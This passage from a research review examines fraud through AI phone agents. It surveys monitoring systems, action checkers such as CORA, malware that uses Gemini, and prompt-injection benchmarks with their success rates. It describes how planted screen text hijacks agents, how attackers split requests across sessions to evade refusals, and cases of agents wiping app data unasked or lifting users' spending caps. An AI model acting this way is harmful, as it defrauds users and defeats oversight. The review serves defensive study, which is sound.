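A provider that refused every flagged request would turn away one in nine honest users. If it sent flagged requests to human reviewers, they would have to read more than 110 to find each case of misuse. Using GPT-5.4 as the checker would be hardly better, since only about 1.1% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

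The 11.1% is uncertain because it comes from 16 mistakes in 144 benign tasks. The true rate for such tasks could plausibly be between 7% and 17%. It could be even higher for real marketing and customer service work, which looks more like a scam than the test's benign tasks do.

The checker would be more useful on requests from accounts that already look suspicious. If one request in ten from those accounts were misuse, about half of its flags would be correct. A provider could also use the checker to choose which requests go through the slower self-review, although Sun and colleagues did not test that combination.

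### Checking every action

Some requests can't be judged before the agent has seen the screen. The first stage of *SeerGuard* (2026), a safety system for phone agents, therefore blocks only openly harmful instructions, such as one to forward all verification codes to a stranger's number. A request to share the first picture in an album passes this stage, because the risk depends on the picture. The second stage predicts the effect of each proposed action and assesses that effect.

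*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to set how cautious such a system should be. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each action the agent proposes from 0 to 1, based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, examines the action and decides whether to end the task, ask the user or have the agent think again. Both models keep to the user's original goal and treat any text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions.

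The operator chooses the threshold by first choosing a risk budget, *α*. Feng and colleagues take *n* steps that people or software have already labelled as harmful or safe, and count the harmful steps, *H(τ)*, that the Guardian would let through at threshold *τ*. They then use the highest threshold for which

*(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α*

With 1,075 labelled steps and a budget of 5%, the Guardian may let through at most 52 harmful ones. If future steps come from the same mix, on average no more than 5% of them will be both harmful and carried out.

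This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the 5% is a share of *all* steps. If one step in a thousand is harmful, an agent with no safeguards meets a budget of 1%. The guarantee also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but fraudsters change their methods when something stops working. One of Feng and colleagues' own tests of the full system exceeded the 5% budget. The agent carried out harmful actions in 5.67% of steps, presumably because the Diagnostician allowed some actions that the Guardian had stopped.

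### CORA on the Phone-Harm benchmark

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on Phone-Harm, a benchmark they built with 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks. The harmful tasks are split equally between deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and mistakes by the agent. More than half of the deliberate misuse tasks are privacy theft, so the benchmark only partly covers fraud.

On the harmful tasks, harmful steps that were carried out made up 3.58% of all steps with AutoGLM alone and 4.37% with CORA added to it. By this measure CORA did not make the agent safer, though the harmful share of the steps carried out fell from 6.42% to 5.34%. Feng and colleagues emphasise that "goal achievement" rose from 44.44% to 79.80%, but their appendix defines this as the share of steps carried out, not whether the agent finished the user's task.

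CORA scored 85.29 out of 100 for choosing the right response to a harmful step, compared with 39.56 for AutoGLM. It rarely interfered with benign tasks, running the Diagnostician on only 0.42% of their steps. The checks added less than a second to an average step of about 20 seconds, though a step that the Guardian stopped took 34 seconds.

However, the comparisons between systems are hard to trust. Adding simple keyword rules to AutoGLM appears to raise its rate of harmful steps from 3.58% to 24.37%, which is strange for a filter that can only block actions. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another research group, CORA caught 76.47% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 53.92% of the safe ones. An operator would need to test CORA on its own users' tasks before relying on the low false-alarm rate from Phone-Harm.

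*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) criticises Phone-Harm for labelling individual steps without checking what each action led to. It uses 32 purpose-built apps that record the effect of every action, and counts a step as a violation only if it actually did something the user had not authorised or a policy forbade. It also distinguishes the violation itself from earlier steps at which it was already reasonable to intervene. For example, opening a banking app is harmless, but once the agent has selected the wrong recipient, there is good reason to stop it before it presses "confirm".

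MobileGrail runs on the phone itself, so the user's screens don't have to go to a server. In 210 harmful runs, mostly in apps that were not in its training data, it intercepted 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same underlying model without the training. Interventions that came too early fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. A typical check took 4.7 seconds on a recent phone processor, which would be noticeable in a task with twenty steps.

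CORA and MobileGrail are most useful when the phone's owner is the potential victim. MobileGrail mainly compares actions with what the user has authorised, and a fraudster has authorised the fraud. A fraudster also wouldn't choose to install MobileGrail.

### Who answers the confirmation question

Commercial providers already restrict risky actions. Google's safety policies list seven categories of action that can trigger a confirmation request or a block, including payments, sending messages, creating accounts and accepting legal terms. Its sample instructions for developers go further and tell the agent to ask before logging in to any account and never to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

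Google does not control the phone, however, so the developer's software has to show the question to the user, wait for an answer and report it back. Developers can also switch off some of the policies, although Google warns that the model may still request confirmation in some cases. Google also offers a scan of screenshots for prompt injection, but it is off by default. Anthropic's arrangement is similar. According to its developer guide, *Computer use tool*, the customer's application carries out every action, in an environment that the customer controls.

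Confirmation therefore works well when the user is the intended victim, but poorly when the user is the fraudster. If a misled assistant is about to pay a stranger, its owner can look at the amount and say no. A fraudster who is asked whether to send a scam message will say yes. The question may still slow a large operation if a person has to answer it every time, but whether a person has to answer depends on software that the fraudster may have written.

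### Watching accounts over time

When an action is harmful only because it is repeated, a single request doesn't reveal the harm. For example, a request to press a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm cheating advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues used this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025) to explain how Anthropic monitors agents that operate computers.

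In this method, a model reduces each interaction to a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern and rates the possible harm. A human reviewer reads the worrying reports, checks the interactions they cite along with a random sample of the user's other requests, and decides whether there has been a violation. The company can then warn or ban the user.

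The reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also tested how well the system classified harmful users but did not publish the results, so nobody outside the company can say what share of click farms it would find.

Anthropic combines this with faster checks. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, which are models that check for particular violations during a conversation, and an option to disable the computer-use tool for suspicious accounts. The slower investigations are partly meant to find harm that the standard detection missed, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).

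Providers have still published little about enforcement against fraud. In early 2025, the worst misuse of computer control that Sumers and colleagues had seen, apart from deliberate testing, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and one of its seven subjects is scams and fraud. The examples include a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users and an operator who was developing a shop for stolen payment-card records. They show that a provider can find and remove fraudsters among its customers. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how much fraud it misses.

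The same report describes how safeguards fail. An Iranian group used Claude to build fake login pages and other tools for stealing information. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into smaller tasks across separate sessions. In another case, a criminal spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a company. Stolen keys make account monitoring harder because the activity appears under an innocent customer's name.

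Fake reviews pose a similar problem even without a stolen key. A provider can see a pattern only in the activity that reaches it. If a hundred phones each request one five-star review from a different account, no single account looks unusual. The review site is better placed to notice the pattern because it receives all hundred reviews.

### When nobody hosts the model

All four of Sun and colleagues' defences assume that a provider runs the model as a service. Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave out these defences, along with any confirmation step or monitoring. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the user can weaken with further training. Sun and colleagues call this an open problem and leave it to future research.

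Banning an account also doesn't stop a finished product that runs without the provider's models. In a case unrelated to fraud, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform kept working after the ban because it ran on local models.

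## Has fraud of this kind been seen outside the laboratory?

Criminals already use AI to operate victims' phones, but none of the published cases below is a confirmed fraud in which a phone-interface agent operated the apps from start to finish. Advertising fraudsters have used image-recognition software to find and tap adverts automatically. Banking malware has used general AI models, such as Google's Gemini, to help find buttons on the screen, but investigators have not reported a case in which such a model moved a victim's money.

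The table orders the cases roughly by how much of the fraud AI carried out. An app counts as targeted if criminals prepared their malware to attack it, whether or not they stole from its users.

| Case | What AI did | Who or what operated the phone | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android.Phantom (advertising fraud) | Recognised adverts and tapped them | Image recognition, scripts, sometimes people | Six games with about 155,000 downloads |
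| RatHat (banking malware) | Found buttons, directed taps, ranked victims | People, with help from AI | Nearly 100 control consoles |
| PromptSpy (remote-control malware) | Found the taps that kept the malware running | People, apart from that one task | No confirmed victims |
| ArcticRAT (banking malware) | Found security codes in stolen messages | People | – |
| Doublespeed (phone farm) | Created accounts, videos and comments | Not known | More than 1,000 phones |
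| RemControl (banking malware) | Helped to build it | No evidence that AI did | More than 30 apps targeted |
| PlayPraetor (banking malware) | None reported | People | Nearly 200 apps targeted |
| SIMCARTEL (fake-account service) | None reported | Not stated | About 50 million accounts, nearly €5 million lost |

### Android.Phantom and the automated click

Advertising fraud is easy to automate because advertisers often pay for each click on an advert, and software can do the clicking. A fraudster can then charge them for an audience that doesn't exist. Doctor Web's *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps* (2026) describes malware that does this clicking on ordinary people's phones.

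Android.Phantom spread partly through six games in the phone maker Xiaomi's app store. The games were harmless until late September 2025, when their developer issued updates containing the malware. It opens websites in a hidden browser, captures images of some adverts and uses an image-recognition model to decide where to tap. Earlier click malware relied on fixed instructions. Paganini (2026) points out in *Machine learning–powered Android Trojans bypass script-based Ad Click detection* that image recognition copes better with adverts that change.

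A second mode sends the criminals live video of the hidden browser so they can tap, scroll and type in it themselves. In October the developer added modules that used only fixed scripts, so the same operation was using AI, people and scripts at the same time.

The six games had about 155,000 downloads in total, but the number of infected phones may be lower because some people may have deleted a game before the update. The criminals also hid the malware in altered versions of Spotify and other streaming apps. On one download site, 16 of the 20 apps the editors recommended contained it. Doctor Web does not estimate how much advertisers lost.

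Android.Phantom automates more of its fraud than any other case in the table, but it isn't a phone-interface agent, because its model only recognises parts of adverts on a web page.

### PromptSpy

In February 2026 the security company ESET found PromptSpy, Android malware that could do something closer to this kind of fraud. It queries Gemini about what is on the victim's screen, and ESET calls it the first known Android malware to use generative AI in this way.

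PromptSpy uses Gemini only to avoid being closed. Android keeps a list of recently used apps, and an owner can close an app by swiping it off the list. Many phones also let the owner lock an app in the list, but the steps differ between manufacturers, so a fixed script that works on one phone may fail on another. PromptSpy instead uses the same loop as a phone-interface agent, where Gemini chooses each tap from a description of the screen until it confirms that the app is locked.

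PromptSpy's operators do the rest themselves. Once the victim has turned on an accessibility service for the malware, the operators can watch the screen remotely and tap, swipe and type as if they were holding the phone. The malware can also record the screen and capture the phone's unlock PIN. ESET describes remote access as the malware's main purpose and the AI as a relatively minor part of its code.

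PromptSpy may never have had a victim. ESET had not seen it in its telemetry, the reports that its security products send from customers' devices, so it said the malware might be only a proof of concept. The samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Three samples of an earlier version without AI were uploaded from Hong Kong in January, and four samples of the newer version were uploaded from Argentina in February.

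But there are also signs of preparation for real fraud. The malware had its own distribution website, and its name and icon imitated those of the American bank Chase. A related app showed a fake bank page in Spanish. ESET concluded that the campaign was financially motivated and seemed to be aimed mainly at people in Argentina. ESET reported no thefts, and both websites were offline by the time it examined them. Somebody probably planned to use PromptSpy against bank customers, but it is not known whether they succeeded.

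In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that the AI component receives its goal from a separate part of the program. Google's analysts think the developers meant to use the component for other tasks on the phone as well. ESET had written that the model and the prompt were fixed in the code. Both could be right if the developers built a general component and had so far given it only one task.

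Google presents PromptSpy as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. That is a reasonable reading of the design, but the analysis is based on what the code could do and does not describe any theft that Gemini carried out.

PromptSpy also depends on Gemini, a model that Google hosts, which gave Google a way to interfere. Google says it has disabled the assets associated with the activity. Losing access to Gemini would stop the malware from working out how to lock itself in place, but wouldn't by itself end the operators' remote control of the phone. Google also found that the operators could remotely replace the malware's Gemini access key, so blocking one key might not be enough.

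### RatHat

RatHat, the malware with fake login screens mentioned earlier, has gone further than PromptSpy and shows clearer signs of criminal use. The security company Zimperium published an analysis of it in September 2026. *New 'RatHat' Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the malware sends a description of the victim's screen to an AI assistant, apparently Gemini. The assistant replies with the position of a named button or an instruction to scroll, and the malware acts on it.

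In *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, Arntz (2026) calls this "semi-autonomous" control of the device. The malware can navigate screens that its developers did not script it to handle. It also collects passwords, text messages and one-time codes, which may give its operators most of what they need to take over an account. Victims first have to install the app from outside the official store and turn on its accessibility service, a step that newer Android restrictions are meant to make harder.

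In a second analysis, the security company Cleafy examined the web console that criminals use to manage phones infected with RatHat and traced nearly 100 deployments of it since April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *RatHat Android Malware Console Uses Gemini to Identify Higher-Value Victims* (2026). Cleafy thinks the developers rent RatHat out and each customer runs a separate copy, which suggests dozens of criminal customers. The number of deployments doesn't show how many phones they infected or how much they stole, because one console could control thousands of phones or none.

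The latest version of the console has Gemini estimate each victim's bank balance from stolen text messages, then sorts the phones into high-value and mid-value groups. Cleafy described the model's job as "deciding which victims are worth an operator's time" and found nothing in its samples that used the model to move money.

RatHat uses AI to operate the screen and choose victims, but people still carry out the theft. This division of labour makes misuse harder for a model's provider to recognise. A request for the position of a button looks much the same whether it comes from malware or from a tool for blind users. A request to estimate a stranger's bank balance from their messages is more suspicious, but a bookkeeping app might send a similar request about its own user.

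### AI that reads messages or writes code

Other criminals use AI without letting it operate anything. Researchers described one example, the malware ArcticRAT, in November 2026. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that people use it to secretly control a victim's phone, while xAI's AI model Grok identifies security codes in stolen messages. Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* adds that Grok also looks for account balances.

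A fraud toolkit called Godfather Tech became known in December. *Godfather Tech Android Malware* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the toolkit can impersonate 182 banks and uses stolen texts to profile victims.

It makes sense for criminals to begin here. A person working by remote control can attend to only a few phones at once, so a model that picks out the richest victims or the latest security code saves time. Mistakes also matter less. If the model overestimates somebody's balance, the operator wastes a few minutes, whereas a wrong tap during a transfer could alert the victim or the bank.

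RemControl, Android malware that the security company Group-IB disclosed in September, targets more than 30 financial apps, mainly in France and Italy. *Android malware coded with AI* (Fernandez, 2026) explains that AI helped to produce some of its components, including phishing pages, but that there is no evidence that a model operates the infected phone. The label "AI malware" therefore needs checking, because it is not enough to show that a model is operating the phone.

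### Banking fraud without AI

Criminals automated transfers on victims' phones before they had language models. SharkBot, an Android trojan from 2021, used an accessibility service to fill in the fields of a banking app and start a transfer by itself. Such malware can run unsupervised, but like any script it may fail when a bank redesigns its screens.

Many criminals avoid that problem by having people do the work. In June 2025 Cleafy investigated PlayPraetor, malware that gives its operators complete control of an infected phone in real time. It came with fake screens for nearly 200 banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. Albiriox, which Cleafy first observed in September 2025, also allows remote control and lists more than 400 financial apps as targets. Its developers rent it out on criminal forums.

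In April 2026 Zimperium identified four more active campaigns that together targeted over 800 banking, cryptocurrency and social media apps, according to Financial IT's *Zimperium zLabs Uncovers Four Active Android Banking Trojan Campaigns* (2026). These totals show that criminals prepare to attack a wide range of apps, but the totals can't be added together because different malware often targets the same apps. They also don't measure losses.

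Fraudsters who can rent such malware don't need an agent to empty an account. An agent would help most where a script keeps breaking or where there are more infected phones than people to operate them. Completion rates in laboratory tests suggest that current models could manage much of the navigation, but few of those tests involved a bank.

### Fake accounts and phone farms

The frauds described so far take place on a victim's phone. Fraudsters have also run large operations on their own phones, but there is very little public information about the software they used.

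The best-documented case is a Latvian network with 40,000 SIM cards, the target of the police operation SIMCARTEL in October 2025. The network rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries, which customers could use to register anonymously with over 160 online services. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* estimates that the service helped to create around 50 million accounts and that losses were nearly €5 million.

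About 1,700 people in Austria lost at least €4.5 million, an average of roughly €2,600 each. In Latvia, 1,500 people lost around €420,000, or €280 each. The 50 million accounts amount to more than 15,000 for each of the 3,200 known victims. Most of the accounts may have been used for other purposes or without success, but the network probably also has many victims whom the police have not linked to it.

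Eurojust, the EU agency that helped coordinate the case, says the frauds behind these figures included fake investment sites, second-hand sales that led to phishing pages, and messages to parents from someone posing as a son or daughter with a new number. In one scheme, criminals phoned mainly Russian-speaking victims and pretended to be police officers, then visited them with forged identification to collect the money.

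Neither announcement mentions AI, and neither says what software the customers used or who wrote the messages. Creating 50 million accounts surely took automation, but ordinary sign-up scripts could have done much of it. The police stressed that the suspects had not been found guilty.

AI has a clearer role at Doublespeed, the start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that has a phone farm of more than 1,000 devices. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reports that AI generates the accounts and posts, while a person does the last 5 percent of the work, the "touch up". After a hacker gained control of the phones in 2025, 404 Media found that the accounts often promoted products without disclosing that the posts were advertisements.

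AI therefore wrote the content, but nobody outside the company knows whether it also operated the apps. Doublespeed says on its website that its system imitates natural use of real phones, which either scripts or a phone-interface agent might do. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*, about a later break-in, says that the company also uses AI to post comments. That could mean that a model chose the taps or only that it supplied the text.

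Doublespeed's business is closer to fake reviews than to theft, because the harm comes from invented people who seem to like a product. According to 404 Media, the service clearly breaks the rules of every major social media platform. It is the public case that most resembles an agent operating a fraudster's own phones, but the fact needed to establish whether it is one is missing.

### Why a confirmed case would be hard to find

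AI companies' threat reports mostly describe other kinds of crime. In the February edition of its threat tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers used AI to speed up target research, social engineering and malware writing. In the May edition, it says that attackers, like other users, use AI most often for research and troubleshooting. The main example in that edition of a model operating a phone is PromptSpy.

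Neither edition confirms a fraud run by an agent that operates phone apps. Nor do the Anthropic cases described earlier or the police announcements about SIMCARTEL. A court file or a less publicised investigation could still document one. There are also good reasons why such a fraud might never become public.

When a review site receives a rating or a bank receives a transfer request, it usually isn't told what software, if any, submitted it. The victim of a scam can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent the message.

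Companies that host AI models may receive the screenshots and the requested taps, but they often don't learn whether anyone lost money. Some customers hide their identities by using intermediaries, and Google reports that criminals use automated sign-ups and resold access to obtain AI accounts anonymously. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model themselves, no model provider receives the screenshots or taps.

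Police might find the software when they seize a phone farm, but they don't necessarily need to explain how it worked. The charges in the Latvian case concern payment data, money laundering, and equipment or data used to disguise devices on a phone network. Prosecutors can try to prove these without establishing how anyone filled in a registration form.

A simple model shows how little an empty record can prove. Suppose investigators identify and publicise each agent-run fraud operation with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* operations produce no public case is

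*P(no public case) = (1 − d)ⁿ*

If *d* were 1%, the record would have about a 60% chance of being empty after 50 operations and about a 5% chance after 300. Nobody has measured *d*, and if it were 0.1%, the record would probably still be empty after 300 operations.

Fraud by an agent is surely more likely to be discovered and reported if it uses malware than if it runs on the fraudster's own phones. Malware has to reach victims, so security companies obtain copies, which they can take apart to see when the program uses a model. These companies also sell protection, so they have good reason to publicise new threats. They have not yet reported malware in which a model empties bank accounts by itself, which is moderate evidence that such malware is still rare. An agent on a fraudster's own phones leaves no program on anyone else's device, so we can infer almost nothing about how common this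 kind of fraud is from the lack of a confirmed case.

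## Can a fraudster misuse an agent that belongs to someone else?

A stranger can often redirect someone else's agent by planting content where the agent will read it. In tests on phones, such content misled most agents in roughly a third to two-thirds of cases. Few of those tests continued as far as a payment, and there seems to be no public record yet of anyone losing money because a stranger misled their phone agent.

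### Why an honest user's agent is a target

An agent may already have the access that a fraudster finds hardest to get. It works on a phone that the bank recognises, in apps where its owner is signed in, and it may be able to pay with a saved card, so the fraudster may not need malware. It also routinely reads emails, reviews and product descriptions from strangers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

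Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request and the text on the screen together. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of Android agents, attributes the weakness to the lack of strict separation between trusted instructions and untrusted text. For example, a user might ask an agent to save a soup recipe when somebody has left a comment asking readers' assistants to save a salad recipe instead. A person would ignore the comment, but an agent may follow it and save the wrong recipe.

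Deceptive screen elements trick the agent by how they look. For example, a pop-up may look like a message from the phone itself, so the agent presses its button as if that were a step in the task.

Someone who controls a web page can hide text in its code, but *MobileProbe* (2026) describes this as largely infeasible for outsiders on Android phones, because Android isolates apps from one another. Outsiders mostly have to use content that a person could also see, which protects the user only if they are watching.

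### Misleading text in ordinary apps

*Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentHazard, a benchmark that measures what an outsider could do with ordinary content. The imagined attacker can publish a post, describe a product or send a message, but can't alter the app, the phone or the agent. Real apps rarely contain text aimed at agents, so the researchers' software replaced a piece of text on the screen as the agent read it.

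Liu and colleagues prepared 122 tasks in 12 apps and planted one misleading item, usually a few words long, in each. They tested six agents, most of them with more than one model, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They counted a run as misled if the agent tapped where the text directed it or wrongly ended the task. They report that the text misled agents in 42.0% of runs on average, although their 13 individual results average 41.2%. The lowest rate was 8.8%, for UI-TARS-1.5, and the others ranged from 31.8% to 59.0%. Average task completion fell from 30.8% to 17.2%.

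AgentHazard doesn't separately count the tests that involve money or credentials. A wrong tap might open a payment page or just the wrong note, and Liu and colleagues leave financial fraud to future work. In the worst case they describe, an agent told to delete particular recipes acted on a false message and erased all the app's data without asking the user. They chose that run as an extreme example, but it shows that an agent can cause more damage than the planted text specifies.

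A second part of AgentHazard compares models on more than 3,000 single-screen scenarios from commercial apps. Models were often easier to mislead when they received an image of the screen as well as its structured description. The rate at which GPT-5 was misled rose from 11.5% with the description alone to 24.5% with both, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate stayed at about 11%.

### Fake pop-ups and notifications

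*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 110 tests of phone agents, using 14 apps on Android emulators. In 75 tests, a deceptive pop-up or text-message prompt interrupts the agent during its task. Another 11 check whether the agent mishandles sensitive information already on the phone. In the remaining 24, the user makes a harmful request and nobody misleads the agent, but the published rates include these tests too.

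The benchmark's "vulnerability rate" leaves out runs in which the agent failed for unrelated reasons:

*vulnerability rate = (full + partial attack successes) / (all tests − unrelated failures)*

Excluding 37 unrelated failures, GPT-5 had six full and six partial successes in 73 runs, a combined rate of 16.4%. A language model judged the runs, and a human expert who checked all 110 of GPT-4o's runs agreed with it in 93.6% of cases.

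The researchers labelled 43 of the 110 tests as fraud, which includes phishing, fake customer support and bogus subscriptions. They labelled 67 as privacy leakage, which covers photos and locations as well as personal details. A test can have both labels, so the two counts can't be added, and neither gives the number of tests that involved passwords. Fraud and disinformation had the highest success rates across models, with several agents above 45%.

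The table shows how often each model was misled or, in some GhostEI-Bench tests, complied with a harmful request. A dash means the researchers did not report a result for that model.

| Model | AgentHazard, single screens | GhostEI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8% | – |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.7% | 50.0% |
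| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 chat | – | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 40.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | – | 56.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | 47.0% |

GPT-5 did well on both benchmarks, but Claude Sonnet 4 did well only on AgentHazard. It had trouble locating items on the screen in GhostEI-Bench, which may explain part of the difference.

Results for UI-TARS are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training UI-TARS-1.5 to operate screens made it more robust, yet a version of it had a rate of 47.0% on GhostEI-Bench. In their experiment with another model, ordinary screen training raised the share of misled runs from 61.5% to 74.6%. It is therefore doubtful that screen training alone explains the good result.

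GhostEI-Bench also assumes an attacker with more access to the phone. The researchers used a helper app on the phone to draw the pop-ups at the right moment, whereas a stranger can post a review without installing anything.

Newer models are not reliably safer. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 142 tasks, with malicious instructions planted in emails, text messages, web pages, social posts, files and the output of software tools. In runs where the agent reached the planted text, the instructions misled Gemini 3 Pro 66.9% of the time, Qwen3.5 51.6%, Kimi K2.5 49.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 47.5%. Two specialised screen agents, GUI-Owl-1.5 and MAI-UI, had lower rates of 44.3% and 40.4%, but they also failed to reach the planted text more often.

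One of the benchmark's seven categories is financial harm, such as unintended purchases and incorrect payments. In that category, Gemini 3 Pro was especially vulnerable, while the other models had much lower rates. An agent's overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of how easily a stranger could make it pay.

### Which kinds of agent are exposed

An agent's design matters as well as its model. In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues tried 11 kinds of attack on five research agents and four commercial ones, usually with ten trials of each. Most of the attacks assume that the victim has installed a harmless-looking app that the attacker controls. On average, 6.3 of the 11 worked against each agent.

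Text injected on the screen misled all five research agents, in two to ten out of ten trials depending on the agent. Three of the four commercial agents resisted it completely. Wu and colleagues think this is because commercial agents rely less on the model. Many use it to interpret the request and then follow a fixed procedure, so text that appears later is less likely to change the plan.

The fourth commercial agent can read the screen using either images or the phone's structured description. Injected text misled it in eight of ten trials when it used images and in none when it used the description. But tampering with the description disrupted it in nine trials when it used the description and in two when it used images. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents compare several sources of information, so that an attacker has to falsify more than one.

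Commercial agents had weaknesses of their own. All four could be made to open an impostor app, because they launched apps without properly checking their identity. Pop-ups that appeared just before a tap misdirected seven of the nine agents. (The paper's introduction says that every agent failed this test, but its detailed results show that two resisted.)

Only one demonstration in the survey obtained banking credentials. The researchers combined several weaknesses to attack a research agent while it was making a bank transfer, and the agent entered a stored bank password into a page they controlled. They assumed the agent kept such passwords in its memory, which a well-designed product should avoid.

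In *When AI starts to take actions*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Shi and Yuen report that they steered a commercial AI phone into exposing messages and other private data despite its safeguards. The maker kept changing its defences, but one method still worked in February 2026.

### Defences with measured effects

Most of the tested defences make the model more sensitive to signs of an attack or add checks before it acts. The table gives the share of runs in which an attack succeeded. "Stalled" means the attack failed but the agent did not finish the user's task.

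| Defence | Agent or model | Without | With | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on misleading screens instead of ordinary ones | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 30.6% | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 44.6% to 43.0% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 47.5% | Little change in task completion |
| Reflection on its own actions | GPT-5 chat | 41.7% | 34.6% | Unrelated failures rose from 26 to 32 |
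| Warning that screen content is untrusted | Qwen3.5 | 51.6% | 37.0% | Stalled runs rose from 2 to 20 |
| The same warning, a scanner and a check before acting | Qwen3.5 | 51.6% | 35.7% | Stalled runs rose from 2 to 24 |
| Stricter checks of the screen and the user's instruction | Mobile-Agent-v2 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Not measured |

The last row covers only injected text. The same changes, which Wu and colleagues made themselves, also reduced the success of badly timed pop-ups from ten out of ten trials to none. Rechecking the screen just before a tap works well against these pop-ups because the agent can see that its target has changed. It helps less when the planted text was there from the start.

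Longer reasoning is not a dependable defence. In GhostEI-Bench, it left Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 40.0% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55.1% to 60.0%.

A warning also leaves the decision with the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Stronger designs separate instructions from screen content in the software itself. For example, one component can read untrusted text while another, which never sees that text, decides which actions the agent may take. *Not an A11y* lists this kind of isolation among recent defences, along with limits on what each component may do. CORA and MobileGrail check each action against the user's original goal before the agent takes it.

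Complete separation is difficult because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions on the screen. If somebody asks it to "do what Anna's email says", the agent has to act on Anna's text and also work out whether she really wrote it.

### Confirmation and limits

Products rely heavily on the user's approval. Gemini may leave the final payment to the user, and Google also aims to have it ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address.

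If the model controls when the user is asked to confirm an action, planted text might cause it to skip the request, whereas a fixed rule outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Google's Chrome browser uses both kinds of check for its own agent. 9to5Google reports that a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banks, triggers a confirmation request, and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, the company is building similar protections against prompt injection into Android.

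The user still has to notice the problem, so a confirmation screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the payment app, because a misled agent could summarise them wrongly. Too many approval requests will also teach people to approve without reading. *AOHP* (2026), which describes a version of Android that tracks and hides sensitive data, acknowledges that its controls depend on approvals users can understand without constant interruption.

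Confirmation also can't protect the user if the agent's answer is itself deceptive. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a staged test by their security company, Blue41. The test showed that text in the description of a €0.02 transfer could make the bank's assistant show the customer a convincing phishing message. That assistant answers questions and doesn't operate a phone, but people might trust a report from a phone-operating agent in the same way.

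Limiting which apps an agent may open reduces the possible damage. Google designs Gemini to stay within the apps relevant to the task. An agent limited this way can't open the banking app while ordering groceries, though it could still send the groceries to the wrong address. Spending limits also help if the agent can't change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps.

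None of the benchmarks above measured how much mandatory confirmation or app limits reduce fraud. Chen, Li and colleagues note that agents with such controls may behave differently from those they tested. The rates they report probably overstate the danger of payment fraud for a carefully restricted product, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to try this on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. These findings are evidence of intent, but the hidden text doesn't show that any agent paid, and neither report is specifically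 about agents that operate phone apps.

The benchmark rates also can't be read as the chance that an ordinary task will go wrong, because the researchers put misleading content in the agent's way. A rough estimate of the number of harmful outcomes is

*N × e × m × s*

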